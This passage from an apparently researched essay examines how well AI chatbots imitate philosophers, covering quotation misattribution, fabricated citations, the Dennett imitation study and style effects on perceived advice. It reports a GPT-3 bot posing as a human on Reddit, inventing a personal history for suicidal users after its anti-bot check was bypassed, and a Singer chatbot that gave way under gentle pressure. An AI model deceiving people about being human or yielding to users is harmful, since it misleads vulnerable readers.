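A different kind of benchmark tests whether a model playing a character keeps to what that character could know. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with 40 real and fictional characters, including Confucius. The researchers first asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, they asked the model, again as Shakespeare, who taught Harmon to play chess. The correct choice was "I cannot answer that question", but models often denied knowing her in one run and named her teacher in the other.

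The researchers call this a compliance gap. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 4.5% on modern concepts such as smartphones, but 87.8% on modern people and characters. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figures were 6.8% and 55.6%, and for the older GPT-4o they were 65.0% and 78.0%. The models had usually recognised that the question was out of bounds but answered it anyway. The test was multiple choice, with the true answer among the options, so the gap may well be smaller in ordinary conversation. The paper gives no separate figure for the Confucius persona, which was asked about the film star Fan Bingbing.

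Anachronisms are fairly harmless to someone seeking advice. Users know that Confucius never heard of Fan Bingbing, and they need a Marcus Aurelius chatbot to discuss modern subjects such as email. An error about the philosopher's reasons is worse, because users are unlikely to notice it.

*Beyond Profile* (2025) studied personas based on the twentieth-century Chinese writer Lu Xun. He had written that the most effective critics of the classics are people who have read them thoroughly, since only they can expose the contradictions. When asked to explain this view as Lu Xun, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered that such critics once revered the classics and that their passion had faded. This is a sensible reason for the same conclusion, but it isn't the one Lu Xun gave. A "Seneca" chatbot that recommended fewer possessions because clutter is stressful would make the same kind of mistake.

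### "Only the dead have seen the end of war"

Many people attribute the line "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato. Ridley Scott's film *Black Hawk Down* (2001) opens with it, General Douglas MacArthur credited it to Plato in a 1962 speech, and the Imperial War Museum in London had it on a wall under Plato's name. Several people asked Suzanne, who runs a website devoted to Plato's dialogues, for the source. He reports in *Did Plato write "Only the dead have seen the end of war"?* (2002) that he could not find the line in any of the dialogues.

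The philosopher George Santayana wrote the line more than two thousand years after Plato died. It is in "Tipperary", an essay in *Soliloquies in England* (1922), as a page of questions about Santayana hosted by IUPUI, a university in Indianapolis, confirms. It is unclear how the line came to be credited to Plato. One of Suzanne's correspondents thought MacArthur had made it popular among American soldiers, but doubted that he started the mistake.

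Santayana, in turn, is widely credited with "The earth has music for those who listen", but the same university page says there is no evidence that he wrote it. In 2014 a researcher traced the line to a poem that Reginald Holmes published in 1955.

People made these mistakes without AI. But the internet text used to train a language model will include "Only the dead" under Plato's name many times, and the model can't check the quotation against Plato's text unless someone supplies it. A model can therefore misquote by repeating a common human error or by making up a sentence.

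Models are generally not good at identifying who wrote a quotation. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models by giving them thousands of quotations and asking who wrote each one. Leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right only about 25 to 27% of the time on one of the two sets of quotations. The models had no access to search, and the researchers had turned their reasoning off. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, so the models would presumably do better on Marcus Aurelius than on most of the nearly 3,000 authors in that set.

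A persona prompt is more likely to lead to invented quotations. In *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT for passages in a novel that refer to Greek mythology, without giving it the novel. Most of the time it produced convincing passages that weren't in the book. Stoic Simple's prompt sets a model much the same task by telling it to mention, as "Marcus", passages he wrote. The ChatGPT of 2024 is out of date, but people still publish quotations invented by AI. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) concerns Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, which contained several from ChatGPT and Claude. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a journalist describes finding invented words under their own name in the European press.

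The large counts cover academic references rather than quotations, and they vary widely. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 331,809 references from a range of models and found 50.3% of them invalid, while *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a rate of 0.6% for ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad consensus. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) says newer models invent fewer references, whereas *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which is about legal citations, finds no consistent decline.

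These figures are not estimates for philosopher chatbots, but they suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the topic. Marcus's passage on getting up in the morning appears thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model will probably quote it more or less correctly. The data contains much less from him on caring for elderly parents, but the prompt still requires the model to supply a passage.

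Sacred texts are a closer comparison, because they also have standard section numbers and readers who care about exact wording. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that outright invention was much less common in AI answers than missing or vague references, such as "The Prophet said" with no book or number. Even a precise reference is not evidence that anyone has looked it up. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records an answer that quoted the Quran's verse on there being no compulsion in religion but numbered it 2:62 instead of 2:256.

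### How to check a quotation

A user can start by asking the chatbot which work, book and section a quotation comes from. Scholars number ancient texts in ways that hardly change between translations, so a genuine quotation should have a specific reference.

| Author | What a full reference looks like | A common trap |
|---|---|---|
| Plato | *Apology* 38a (dialogue and a page number in the margin) | The speaker may be someone Plato disagrees with |
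| Marcus Aurelius | *Meditations* 6.52 (book and section) | Modern paraphrases circulate as translations |
| Epictetus | *Discourses* 2.5 or *Enchiridion* 1 | Quotation sites often give only his name |
| Seneca | *Letters* 2.6 (letter and section) | Seneca often quotes Epicurus, a rival of the Stoics |
| Confucius | *Analects* 11.22 (book and chapter) | Chapter numbers differ slightly between editions |

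A user can then look up that section in a translation. Free ones are enough, including George Long's of Marcus and Epictetus. It helps to compare the meaning rather than the wording, since two accurate translations may share hardly any words. The sentences before and after can show whether the author is reporting someone else's opinion or is about to reject the idea.

If the chatbot can't give a reference, readers can search a complete translation for the most unusual word in the quotation, then for likely synonyms. A failed search doesn't prove that the quotation is false, but if the line appears on hundreds of quotation sites and none of them cites a section, it is probably a paraphrase or an invention.

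"You have power over your mind — not outside events" is among the most popular lines credited to Marcus, and it goes on to promise strength to anyone who realises this. The blog AURELIS's *Deep Readings* (2025) places it in Book VI and credits Project Gutenberg, but gives no section number. Echoes' *Marcus Aurelius*, an anonymous quotation site, calls it a modern paraphrase that matches no single Greek passage, and suggests 4.3 or 6.52 as the likely inspiration. An anonymous site is weak evidence, but anyone can look up the sections it gives. In Long's translation, 6.52 begins "It is in our power to have no opinion about a thing", and goes on to say that things themselves cannot form our judgements for us. This is recognisably related, but it doesn't mention finding strength, and it makes the narrower claim that we can decline to judge something good or bad.

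The same line appears in *StoicLLM* (Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang, 2026), a study of small models prompted or fine-tuned to act as Stoics. The paper prints twelve answers to a question about managing screen time without feeling left out. Five contain a quotation credited to an ancient author, none with a reference. Two of these quotations are the "power over your mind" line. Another answer credits Lucretius with "You are not living, you are merely existing." Lucretius was an Epicurean, not a Stoic, and his only surviving work, a long Latin poem about physics, almost certainly contains no such line. That answer came from a model fine-tuned on 300 examples built from authentic passages of Seneca and Epictetus, so training on real texts evidently doesn't stop a model from producing doubtful quotations.

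### Epictetus and "focus on what you can control"

A chatbot could avoid false quotations and still teach something its philosopher didn't believe. This is most likely to happen with the best-known idea in Stoicism, which opens the *Enchiridion*.

Epictetus begins by saying that our judgements, impulses, desires and aversions are up to us, while our bodies, property, reputations and positions are not. He says that people who treat things outside their power as their own will be frustrated and blame gods and other people, but that those who care only about what is really theirs can never be forced or harmed. He therefore advises readers to ask, whenever something upsets them, whether it concerns what is up to them, and if it doesn't, to be ready to say that it is nothing to them.

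The last step sounds absurd without another Stoic doctrine, that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Health, money and reputation are "indifferents", which can't make a life good or bad. If this is true, someone who loses their reputation has lost nothing good, and their distress rests on a mistake. Otherwise, saying "it is nothing to me" is just a way to avoid thinking about a real loss.

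Modern self-help usually keeps the division without the doctrine, so "Focus on what you can control" becomes advice about where to put your effort. It's often good advice, but it's meant to help you get more of what you want, or feel better while you wait. The two versions differ when we apply them to the woman whose colleague took credit for her work.

| Question | Epictetus | The self-help version |
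|---|---|---|
| What is up to her? | Her judgements, desires and choices | Those, plus her habits, her health and how she comes across |
| Is losing the credit bad for her? | No, because reputation is neither good nor bad | Yes, but dwelling on it won't help |
| Why should she stay calm? | Her belief that she has suffered harm is false | Calm people handle conflict better |
| What would count as success? | Acting honestly and fairly | Getting the credit, or making peace with not getting it |

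This may make Epictetus sound too severe. The Stoics called some indifferents "preferred", such as health, and thought it reasonable to pursue them. In the *Discourses* (2.5) Epictetus says that materials are indifferent but the use we make of them is not. So a Stoic could tell the woman to speak to her colleague, and even to ask for the record to be corrected. Readers can therefore learn little about the philosophy behind a chatbot's answer from its practical steps, and need to look at the reasons it gives and what it treats as a loss.

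Khan and colleagues provide some evidence about which parts of Stoicism models reproduce. They told two small models to "Be a stoic philosopher", asked them 100 modern questions, and had three larger models score the answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. The better model, Qwen3 4B, averaged 4.36 for rational self-governance, which covers the distinction between what is and isn't up to us. It averaged 3.62 for treating virtue as the highest good, and only 1.78 for duty to other people. Adding examples of Stoic writing to the prompt raised the scores for self-governance to 4.89 and virtue to 4.12, but the score for duty to other people rose only to 1.82.

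That is roughly the profile of self-help, which is strong on managing oneself and weak on what one owes to others. Marcus repeatedly says that human beings exist for one another's sake, so a version of him without that idea is badly incomplete. The researchers attribute the omission to a gap in what small models learn. The questions may also contribute, since one about screen time gives even a good Stoic little reason to mention humanity at large. Language models also wrote the questions and marked the answers, and the three judges' average totals ranged from 20 to 29 out of 40. Larger models may do better, but the study didn't test them as Stoics.

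An answer can state a doctrine without using it. One sample answer on screen time includes the heading "Virtue as the only good", then recommends set times for checking devices. For such cases, the marking scheme sensibly scores what a text advocates, not what it merely mentions about Stoicism.

Readers can apply that rule with one follow-up question. The woman could ask the chatbot, "Suppose I do all this and never get the credit. Will I have lost anything good?" Epictetus would say no, but that she could lose something good by lying about her colleague or letting resentment decide what she did. A self-help answer will say that the loss is real but she can grow from it, or that people will notice her work eventually.

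She should ask the question neutrally, because a model may simply agree with a leading one such as "So reputation doesn't matter, right?" She should also check whether the advice fits the answer. If the chatbot says that she would lose nothing good, but still ranks her options by what they would do for her career, it is offering self-help in Stoic vocabulary. She may prefer that, and it may well be better advice for many problems at work, but she shouldn't credit it to Epictetus.

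## Can readers tell an imitation from a philosopher's own words?

In 2022 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby tested whether readers could tell Daniel Dennett's answers from a language model's. Dennett, who died in 2024, was an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, free will and the minds of machines. The team had already used GPT-3 to imitate Kant, but Dennett was still alive, so he could answer the same questions as the model and say what he thought of its answers.

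*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 15 of Daniel Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens in all. Dennett answered each of ten philosophical questions in a paragraph. The model received the same questions laid out as an interview, with Dennett's name where the reply should begin.

The researchers cut each machine answer to roughly the length of Dennett's. They discarded about a third for mechanical reasons, such as being too short or containing the word "Interviewer", and kept the first four that remained for each question, regardless of quality. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes. Readers then saw all five answers in random order and guessed which was Dennett's.

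Schwitzgebel reported the scores of three groups, 425 people in all, in *Results* (2022), a post on his blog, The Splintered Mind. Guessing at random would give 20%. The last column is a rough conversion, explained below.

| Group | People | Average score | Rough equivalent against one imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 of 10 (51%) | 81% |
| Readers of the blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 (48%) | 79% |
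| Paid online participants | 98 | 1.2 of 5 (24%) | 56% |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted that the experts would get at least 80%. No expert got all ten right, and only one got nine. The blog readers did nearly as well as the experts, but they were not a typical audience, since 57% reported graduate degrees in philosophy. The paid participants did barely better than chance, even though they all had college degrees and could earn an extra dollar by getting three of five right.

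It's easy to misread 51% as no better than tossing a coin, but the experts had four wrong answers to avoid. Suppose a reader is $v$ times as likely to choose Dennett's answer as any one machine answer. The chance of choosing correctly among five is then

$$p = \frac{v}{v+4}$$

For the experts, $p = 0.51$ gives $v \approx 4.2$, so they would pick Dennett's answer over a single imitation with probability $v/(v+1)$, or about 81%. This assumes that the four imitations were equally tempting, which they weren't, but it gives a fairer idea of what the experts could do. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much the answers sounded like Dennett, the experts gave his own an average of 3.5 and the machine's 2.3.

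### Where the machine beat Dennett

On two questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's. One of these questions was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that "these smart machines don't have beliefs" because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that some robots already have beliefs and desires, with a reference to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Dennett often cited. Another eight chose a machine answer about chess computers, which was longer than the rules allowed because of a counting error.

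The other question was whether human beings have free will. Dennett joked that anyone able to ask for reasons and weigh them already has it, and that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost it. Eleven experts instead chose a machine answer that began by distinguishing types of freedom. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do, commonly draw such distinctions, and Dennett was a leading compatibilist.

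Readers disagreed about whether the jokes pointed to Dennett or to GPT-3. In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, one reader thought the line about having a baby looked like a computer glitch, while another recognised it as Dennett's because it was clever. A third, who knew GPT-3's habits, took the remark about institutions for one of its sudden changes of subject. One commenter found a better clue that few readers would know to look for, which was that Dennett used first names for people he knew while the model used surnames.

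Dennett told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" and that he would have put his name to a few of the best. Others were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted laws against some uses of such systems.

### Passing for a philosopher and agreeing with one

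The experts had to say which answer Dennett wrote, and an imitation can fool them even if it contradicts him. On the robot question, eleven people who knew his work well chose an answer that was the opposite of his. The two claims differ mainly by a "not", which reverses the view but barely changes the style. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce text like Dennett's, but it doesn't check whether a new sentence follows from his arguments.

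Another answer about free will failed in a different way. The model wrote that *Freedom Evolves* would appear the following year, but Dennett had published that book in 2003, nearly two decades before the model produced the sentence.

The robot question is also less clear-cut than the scores suggest. Dennett told Schwitzgebel he wished he had added a sentence to his reply, because he did think a chess computer was a very limited agent to which we can usefully attribute beliefs. In some of his early work, he readily attributes beliefs to machines. Even a philosopher's own short reply can leave out part of his view, so the experts who chose the wrong answer may have been matching it to views Dennett had published.

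A similar problem arose with a chatbot of Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his arguments about animals and global poverty. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) describes interviewing it about whether scientists should stop experimenting on tiny roundworms that might be sentient. Häyry knows Singer and found the experience "almost authentic", apart from the chatbot's tendency to avoid confrontation. The chatbot first defended the research, arguing that the benefits were large and the harm negligible. When Häyry pressed the case for precaution, it gradually came to agree.

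Singer objected that excessive caution would stop scientific progress, and that it would be odd to ban exposing worms to bad smells when we don't ban people from making them in public. Häyry wonders whether the chatbot might still be right about what Singer's published work implies. That is possible, but the chatbot changed its position under gentle pressure and could simply have been agreeing with its interviewer, so its answers are weak evidence of what his work implies.

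A philosopher and a chatbot imitation can also agree. In IDB's *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher*, interviewers put the same questions to Singer and his chatbot and found the answers closely aligned, though Singer thought the chatbot perhaps "a bit more cautious". Both comparisons were informal interviews, with no blind judging. But in both, the philosopher could say whether the chatbot's answers were acceptable, a check that isn't available to the makers of a Seneca chatbot.

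Researchers have made this check on a larger scale with digital twins, models built to answer as particular living people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies whose twins drew on more than 500 answers from each person. The twins' answers to new questions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper also cites a study in which fine-tuning better captured how someone chats, while retrieval and memory better captured their opinions. If that holds for philosophers, the method that makes a chatbot sound most like Marcus Aurelius may not be the best one for reproducing what he thought.

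### A week on Reddit

Everyone who took the Dennett quiz knew that most of the answers came from a machine, but Reddit users had no such warning in the autumn of 2020. An account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that it posted about once a minute. The text came from Philosopher AI, a public tool that used GPT-3 to answer questions. The tool didn't speak as any particular philosopher, so this case concerns AI answers in general.

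Many of the posts were harmless, such as a popular story about people living in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal users for advice, the account replied that its parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. The reply had 157 upvotes when The Next Web wrote about it, and several people had answered it sincerely. The account had made up these details, much as a chatbot makes up memories of the court of Marcus Aurelius, but the people reading its posts had no reason to suspect this.

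Some users called the account a bot, but it kept posting. One of them asked how anybody could write "so many large, deep posts so rapidly", according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*. Philip Winston, a software engineer, looked into it and thought the writing resembled GPT-3's. He said so on a GPT-3 forum, where a user called Wiskkey noticed that the posts had the same structure as Philosopher AI's output. One comment contained the label "Phil. AI:" in the middle of the text. The answers also tended to be six paragraphs long, which Gizmodo identified as the tool's limit.

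Wiskkey alerted the tool's maker, Murat Ayfer, who confirmed that the posts came from Philosopher AI. Ayfer told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the tool's iPhone app to bypass its test for keeping bots out. He fixed the flaw and the posts stopped, though hundreds of old ones stayed on the site.

Speed, length and a leftover label were the clues that settled whether the text was an imitation. None of them would help someone using a philosopher chatbot. Users expect an instant reply, and the operator can set its length.

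### What newer tests add

Later experiments used better models, and most used general readers as judges. Smithsonian Magazine reported one in which 1,634 people each read five real poems by a famous poet, such as Shakespeare or Emily Dickinson, and five ChatGPT imitations of the same poet. They identified the source correctly about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

How an imitation is made strongly affects how expert readers judge it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of 50 well-known authors by AI models and by writers with graduate training. The judges didn't know which excerpts were AI-written. When the models worked from instructions and examples, judges with the same graduate training strongly preferred the human imitations for style, while college-educated general readers had no significant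 preference.

The team then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The trained judges now chose its version for style about 74% of the time, and the general readers about 80%. A leading AI-text detector flagged only 3% of these excerpts, compared with 97% of the earlier machine excerpts. The amount of text by each author made little difference within the range tested. For authors who write in other languages, the team used a single translator's versions to keep the voice consistent, which a developer could also do for Marcus or Seneca. However, the readers compared one imitation with another, never with the author's own prose, so the results don't give a rate at which readers would mistake a fine-tuned imitation for the original.

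In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats live with two people who both claim to be someone the judge knows, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is real. When all the players were human, judges chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The team then built a system to imitate its lead author. The system retrieved text from ten years of his private chats, and its prompt included his autobiography, a personality profile and notes on his style. The judges were friends who had known him for between two and 13 years. In ten rounds, the system played against another friend who was also imitating him, and the judges chose the system seven times. In 20 rounds, it played against the author himself, and the judges chose him 13 times.

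Neither result differs reliably from chance. A result of 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so the study can't show whether the system is as good as the real man or worse. The author also had to handle two chats at once, and the system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model well behind today's best. A stronger model might do better, but the system imitated one living person with a huge archive of casual messages, and no ancient philosopher left anything comparable.

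The friends' observations are more useful here than the scores. The system used the author's favourite emojis too often, opened three messages in the same way, and summed up everyone's points in a final paragraph. It also let an accusation of incompetence pass, when the real man "would've pushed back". It repeated itself although the prompt had forbidden repeated messages. When the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

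### What an ordinary user can notice

Someone asking "Marcus Aurelius" about a quarrel at work is in a worse position to spot an imitation than any of these judges, because the user sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The Dennett quiz showed participants the real answer alongside the imitations, and Wellyanto's judges knew the man being imitated. The paid participants in the Dennett study are probably the closest match to such a user, and they picked the real answer out of five 24% of the time.

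She can't count on recognising machine-written advice by its quality either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't reliably tell AI answers from expert answers to mental-health questions sent to a newspaper. Readers did somewhat better in *A moral Turing test* (2026), consistently beating chance but staying below 75% accuracy when asked whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. Neither study involved a philosopher's voice.

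Over several replies, a user may notice the faults that Wellyanto's judges found. Every answer might mention death and the Danube, or end with the same kind of summary. She already knows the voice is an imitation, and noticing that it's overdone wouldn't help her judge whether a Stoic would give the advice.

A user can learn more by challenging the chatbot, as Häyry did. If she is asking about a quarrel at work, she could argue for going straight to her manager and see whether "Marcus" agrees, then start a new conversation and argue just as firmly for saying nothing. If the chatbot agrees both times, its advice depends more on what she says than on the *Meditations*. Consistent advice would be weaker evidence of its source, because a model can repeatedly produce a view that Marcus never held.

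Knowing the subject seems to help. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a study of AI-written news with 1,054 participants, found that people who reported more expertise judged more accurately, although participants as a whole couldn't tell machine text from human text. Among the blog readers who nearly matched the Dennett experts, 64% had read more than 100 pages of his work. Their training in philosophy may partly explain their accuracy, but a hundred pages is a realistic amount to read and would cover much of the *Meditations*. Knowing a philosopher's work doesn't fully protect readers, though. On the robot question, experts may have chosen the machine's answer because they were familiar with Dennett's early work.

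## Does a wise-sounding style make advice seem better than it is?

Someone who knows that "Marcus Aurelius" is a machine can still overrate its advice. A wise-sounding style may make advice seem more substantial than the steps it recommends and the reasons it gives for them justify.

Enjoying the style isn't a mistake, and neither is preferring a clear answer to a muddled one, because people can only act on advice they understand. The mistake occurs when two answers contain the same steps and reasons, and readers judge one of them deeper, truer or more useful because of its wording. If $R(a,s)$ is the average rating that readers give to advice $a$ in style $s$, the claim is that

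$$R(a,\text{ancient}) > R(a,\text{plain})$$

for the same $a$. A fair test therefore needs one piece of advice in two styles. Most studies of AI moral advice instead compare a machine's answer with a different answer by a person, so the advice and the style change together.

### Depth where there is none

The clearest evidence that wording alone can make a sentence seem deep comes from sentences that mean nothing. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took such sentences from two websites that shuffle impressive words into grammatical sentences. One site takes its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a popular writer on spirituality and health. A typical sentence is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

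The team asked 280 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to rate ten such statements from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and each of the ten statements averaged above 2. About a third of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

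Students who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did students with larger vocabularies (−0.37). These correlations are modest, and performance on the puzzles accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings. The correlations were weaker for more conventional sayings, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", which suggests that the careful reasoners weren't simply giving everything lower ratings.

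Pennycook and his co-authors offer two explanations. Some readers may start with a strong tendency to accept any statement as meaningful, and some may not notice that a vague statement needs checking. The instructions could have encouraged both, because they asked students to think about what each statement might mean and didn't warn them that some meant nothing. Users of a philosopher chatbot get no such warning either. But a chatbot's advice nearly always has some content, so this experiment can't show how much better impressive wording makes that advice seem.

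*The Guru Effect*, a 2010 paper by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, considers writers whom people already admire and observes that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". We normally count obscurity as a fault, but readers who trust an author assume that a difficult sentence is worth the effort and keep looking for a meaning that would justify it. Sperber argues that when many people do this, their admiration can keep growing, because each reader treats the others' admiration as a further reason for their own.

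Marcus Aurelius has had admirers for centuries, so users could be similarly charitable toward a chatbot that speaks in his voice. However, Sperber's effect depends on obscurity, and most chatbot advice is easy to understand. The effect would make an occasional cryptic line about rivers or stars seem profound, but it would not apply to an instruction such as "go alone".

### Rhymes and long words

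Wording can also make advice seem better by making it easy to take in. The psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested this with rhyme in a 2000 study. They gave people unfamiliar rhyming aphorisms, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", or versions with the same meaning but no rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The difference shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning.

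Unlike most research on AI advice, this experiment kept the claim the same and changed only its form. The usual explanation for the result is that readers mistake fluency, the ease with which they process a text, for a sign of truth.

But if an archaic style is hard to read, its lack of fluency should make the advice seem worse. Daniel Oppenheimer found a similar effect in his 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. Readers judged a text's author to be less intelligent when he made the wording more complex. One experiment used two English translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, and the simpler one made Descartes seem more intelligent.

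So the psychology doesn't support a single prediction about philosopher chatbots. A short, balanced sentence such as "Speak without anger, and name a single deed" could seem like better advice because it is easy to read. George Long's "thou" and long Victorian clauses are harder to read, which might make the advice seem worse unless readers take the difficulty as a sign of depth.

Research on persuasion by language models doesn't settle the matter either. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, Carrasco-Farré (2024) compared arguments by models and by people, using data from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The models' arguments had more complex grammar and vocabulary and used more moral language, yet they were about as persuasive as the human ones. Perhaps the complexity made them less persuasive and the moral language made up for it, or perhaps neither had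 much effect. Comparing finished arguments can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Bullshit as a technical term

The word "bullshit" in the title of Pennycook's paper comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who gave it a precise meaning in *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether the statement is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Because Frankfurt's definition concerns the speaker's attitude, bullshit can happen to be true.

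*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language models often produce text that could meet this definition. On the sceptical view it describes, a model has to respond to every prompt and can sound as if it understands a topic when it doesn't. One reasonable objection is that companies reward models for accuracy during post-training and many chatbots can look things up, so their answers depend at least partly on what is true, whether or not we call that caring.

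Frankfurt's term "bullshit" fits a philosopher chatbot's invented memories better than its practical advice, though it may be fairer to accuse the operator whose prompt asks for those memories.

Frankfurt's idea of bullshit helps explain why style is a poor guide to the quality of advice, though calling an answer bullshit doesn't show that its advice is bad. A person usually has to think about a problem to write a careful, well-organised answer to it, so readers have some reason to treat good prose as a sign of good thinking. A language model can write equally good prose when it is wrong, and it can imitate Seneca's style on subjects his surviving works don't cover.

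People who evaluate AI answers seem to fall back on style as a sign of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass. They were judging AI answers in general, not moral advice.

### GPT-4 against philosophy students

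The main experiment by Aharoni and his colleagues used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour. Five were moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and chose the best answer for each act. They put the same question to GPT-4 and kept its first reply.

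Participants, sampled to match the US population, saw each pair of answers side by side without knowing that a machine had written one of them. The abstract reports 299 adults, but the analysis covers 286. For each of ten qualities, participants chose one answer or said they had no preference. A score of 10 in the table would mean that participants chose GPT-4's answer in all ten pairs, and 0 would mean no overall preference.

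| Quality | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

A lead of 2.96 is equivalent to choosing GPT-4 about six and a half times and the student three and a half. The preference was therefore consistent but far from overwhelming. It was strongest for qualities that formal writing tends to suggest, such as intelligence, and absent for compassion. Style could explain that pattern, but so could GPT-4 reasoning better than the students.

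The answers about the robbery show how hard it is to separate style from content. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that using the money for drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. The mention of rights could be a further reason or just a more formal way of saying that he threatened an innocent person. A philosopher might say it's a further reason, but I doubt that most participants considered the difference.

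Aharoni and his co-authors acknowledge that readers infer a message's meaning and quality from its word choice, so style and content may be hard to separate even in principle. Length also complicates the comparison, because GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to be brief.

Only seven participants suspected a non-human author before the researchers told them about the machine. Afterwards, 80% of all participants identified the machine's answer in more than half of the pairs. When asked what differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. People could evidently notice the style once they had a reason to look for it, although they may have been explaining their guesses after the fact.

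In November 2025 the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, published a reply by Warren, Nichols and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. According to Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, the reply argues that specialised language and other sophisticated wording predispose readers to see the machine as morally superior. Aharoni and one of his co-authors, Eddy Nahmias, published an answer to the reply.

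The original ten pairs can't settle this dispute, because GPT-4's answers differ from the students' in wording, length and reasons at once. Any feature more common in GPT-4's answers will correlate with higher ratings.

### Two contests with a newspaper ethicist

Undergraduates set a low standard for comparison. Two other teams compared AI advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist.

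Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which the researchers thought could explain part of its advantage, but not all of it.

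Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to reduce the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of how to write. They then asked it for advice on 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release.

In the 2023 pilot study, some participants rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, not a clear difference. Other participants saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time overall, but the percentage varied between groups.

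| Group choosing between GPT-4 and Appiah | Chose GPT-4 | Clearly different from an even split? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online participants | 59.6% | Yes |
| Ethics experts (academics and clergy) | 55.5% | No |
| MBA students | 51.3% | No |

News coverage tends to cite the 59.6%, the most favourable of the three figures. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is compatible with a preference in either direction.

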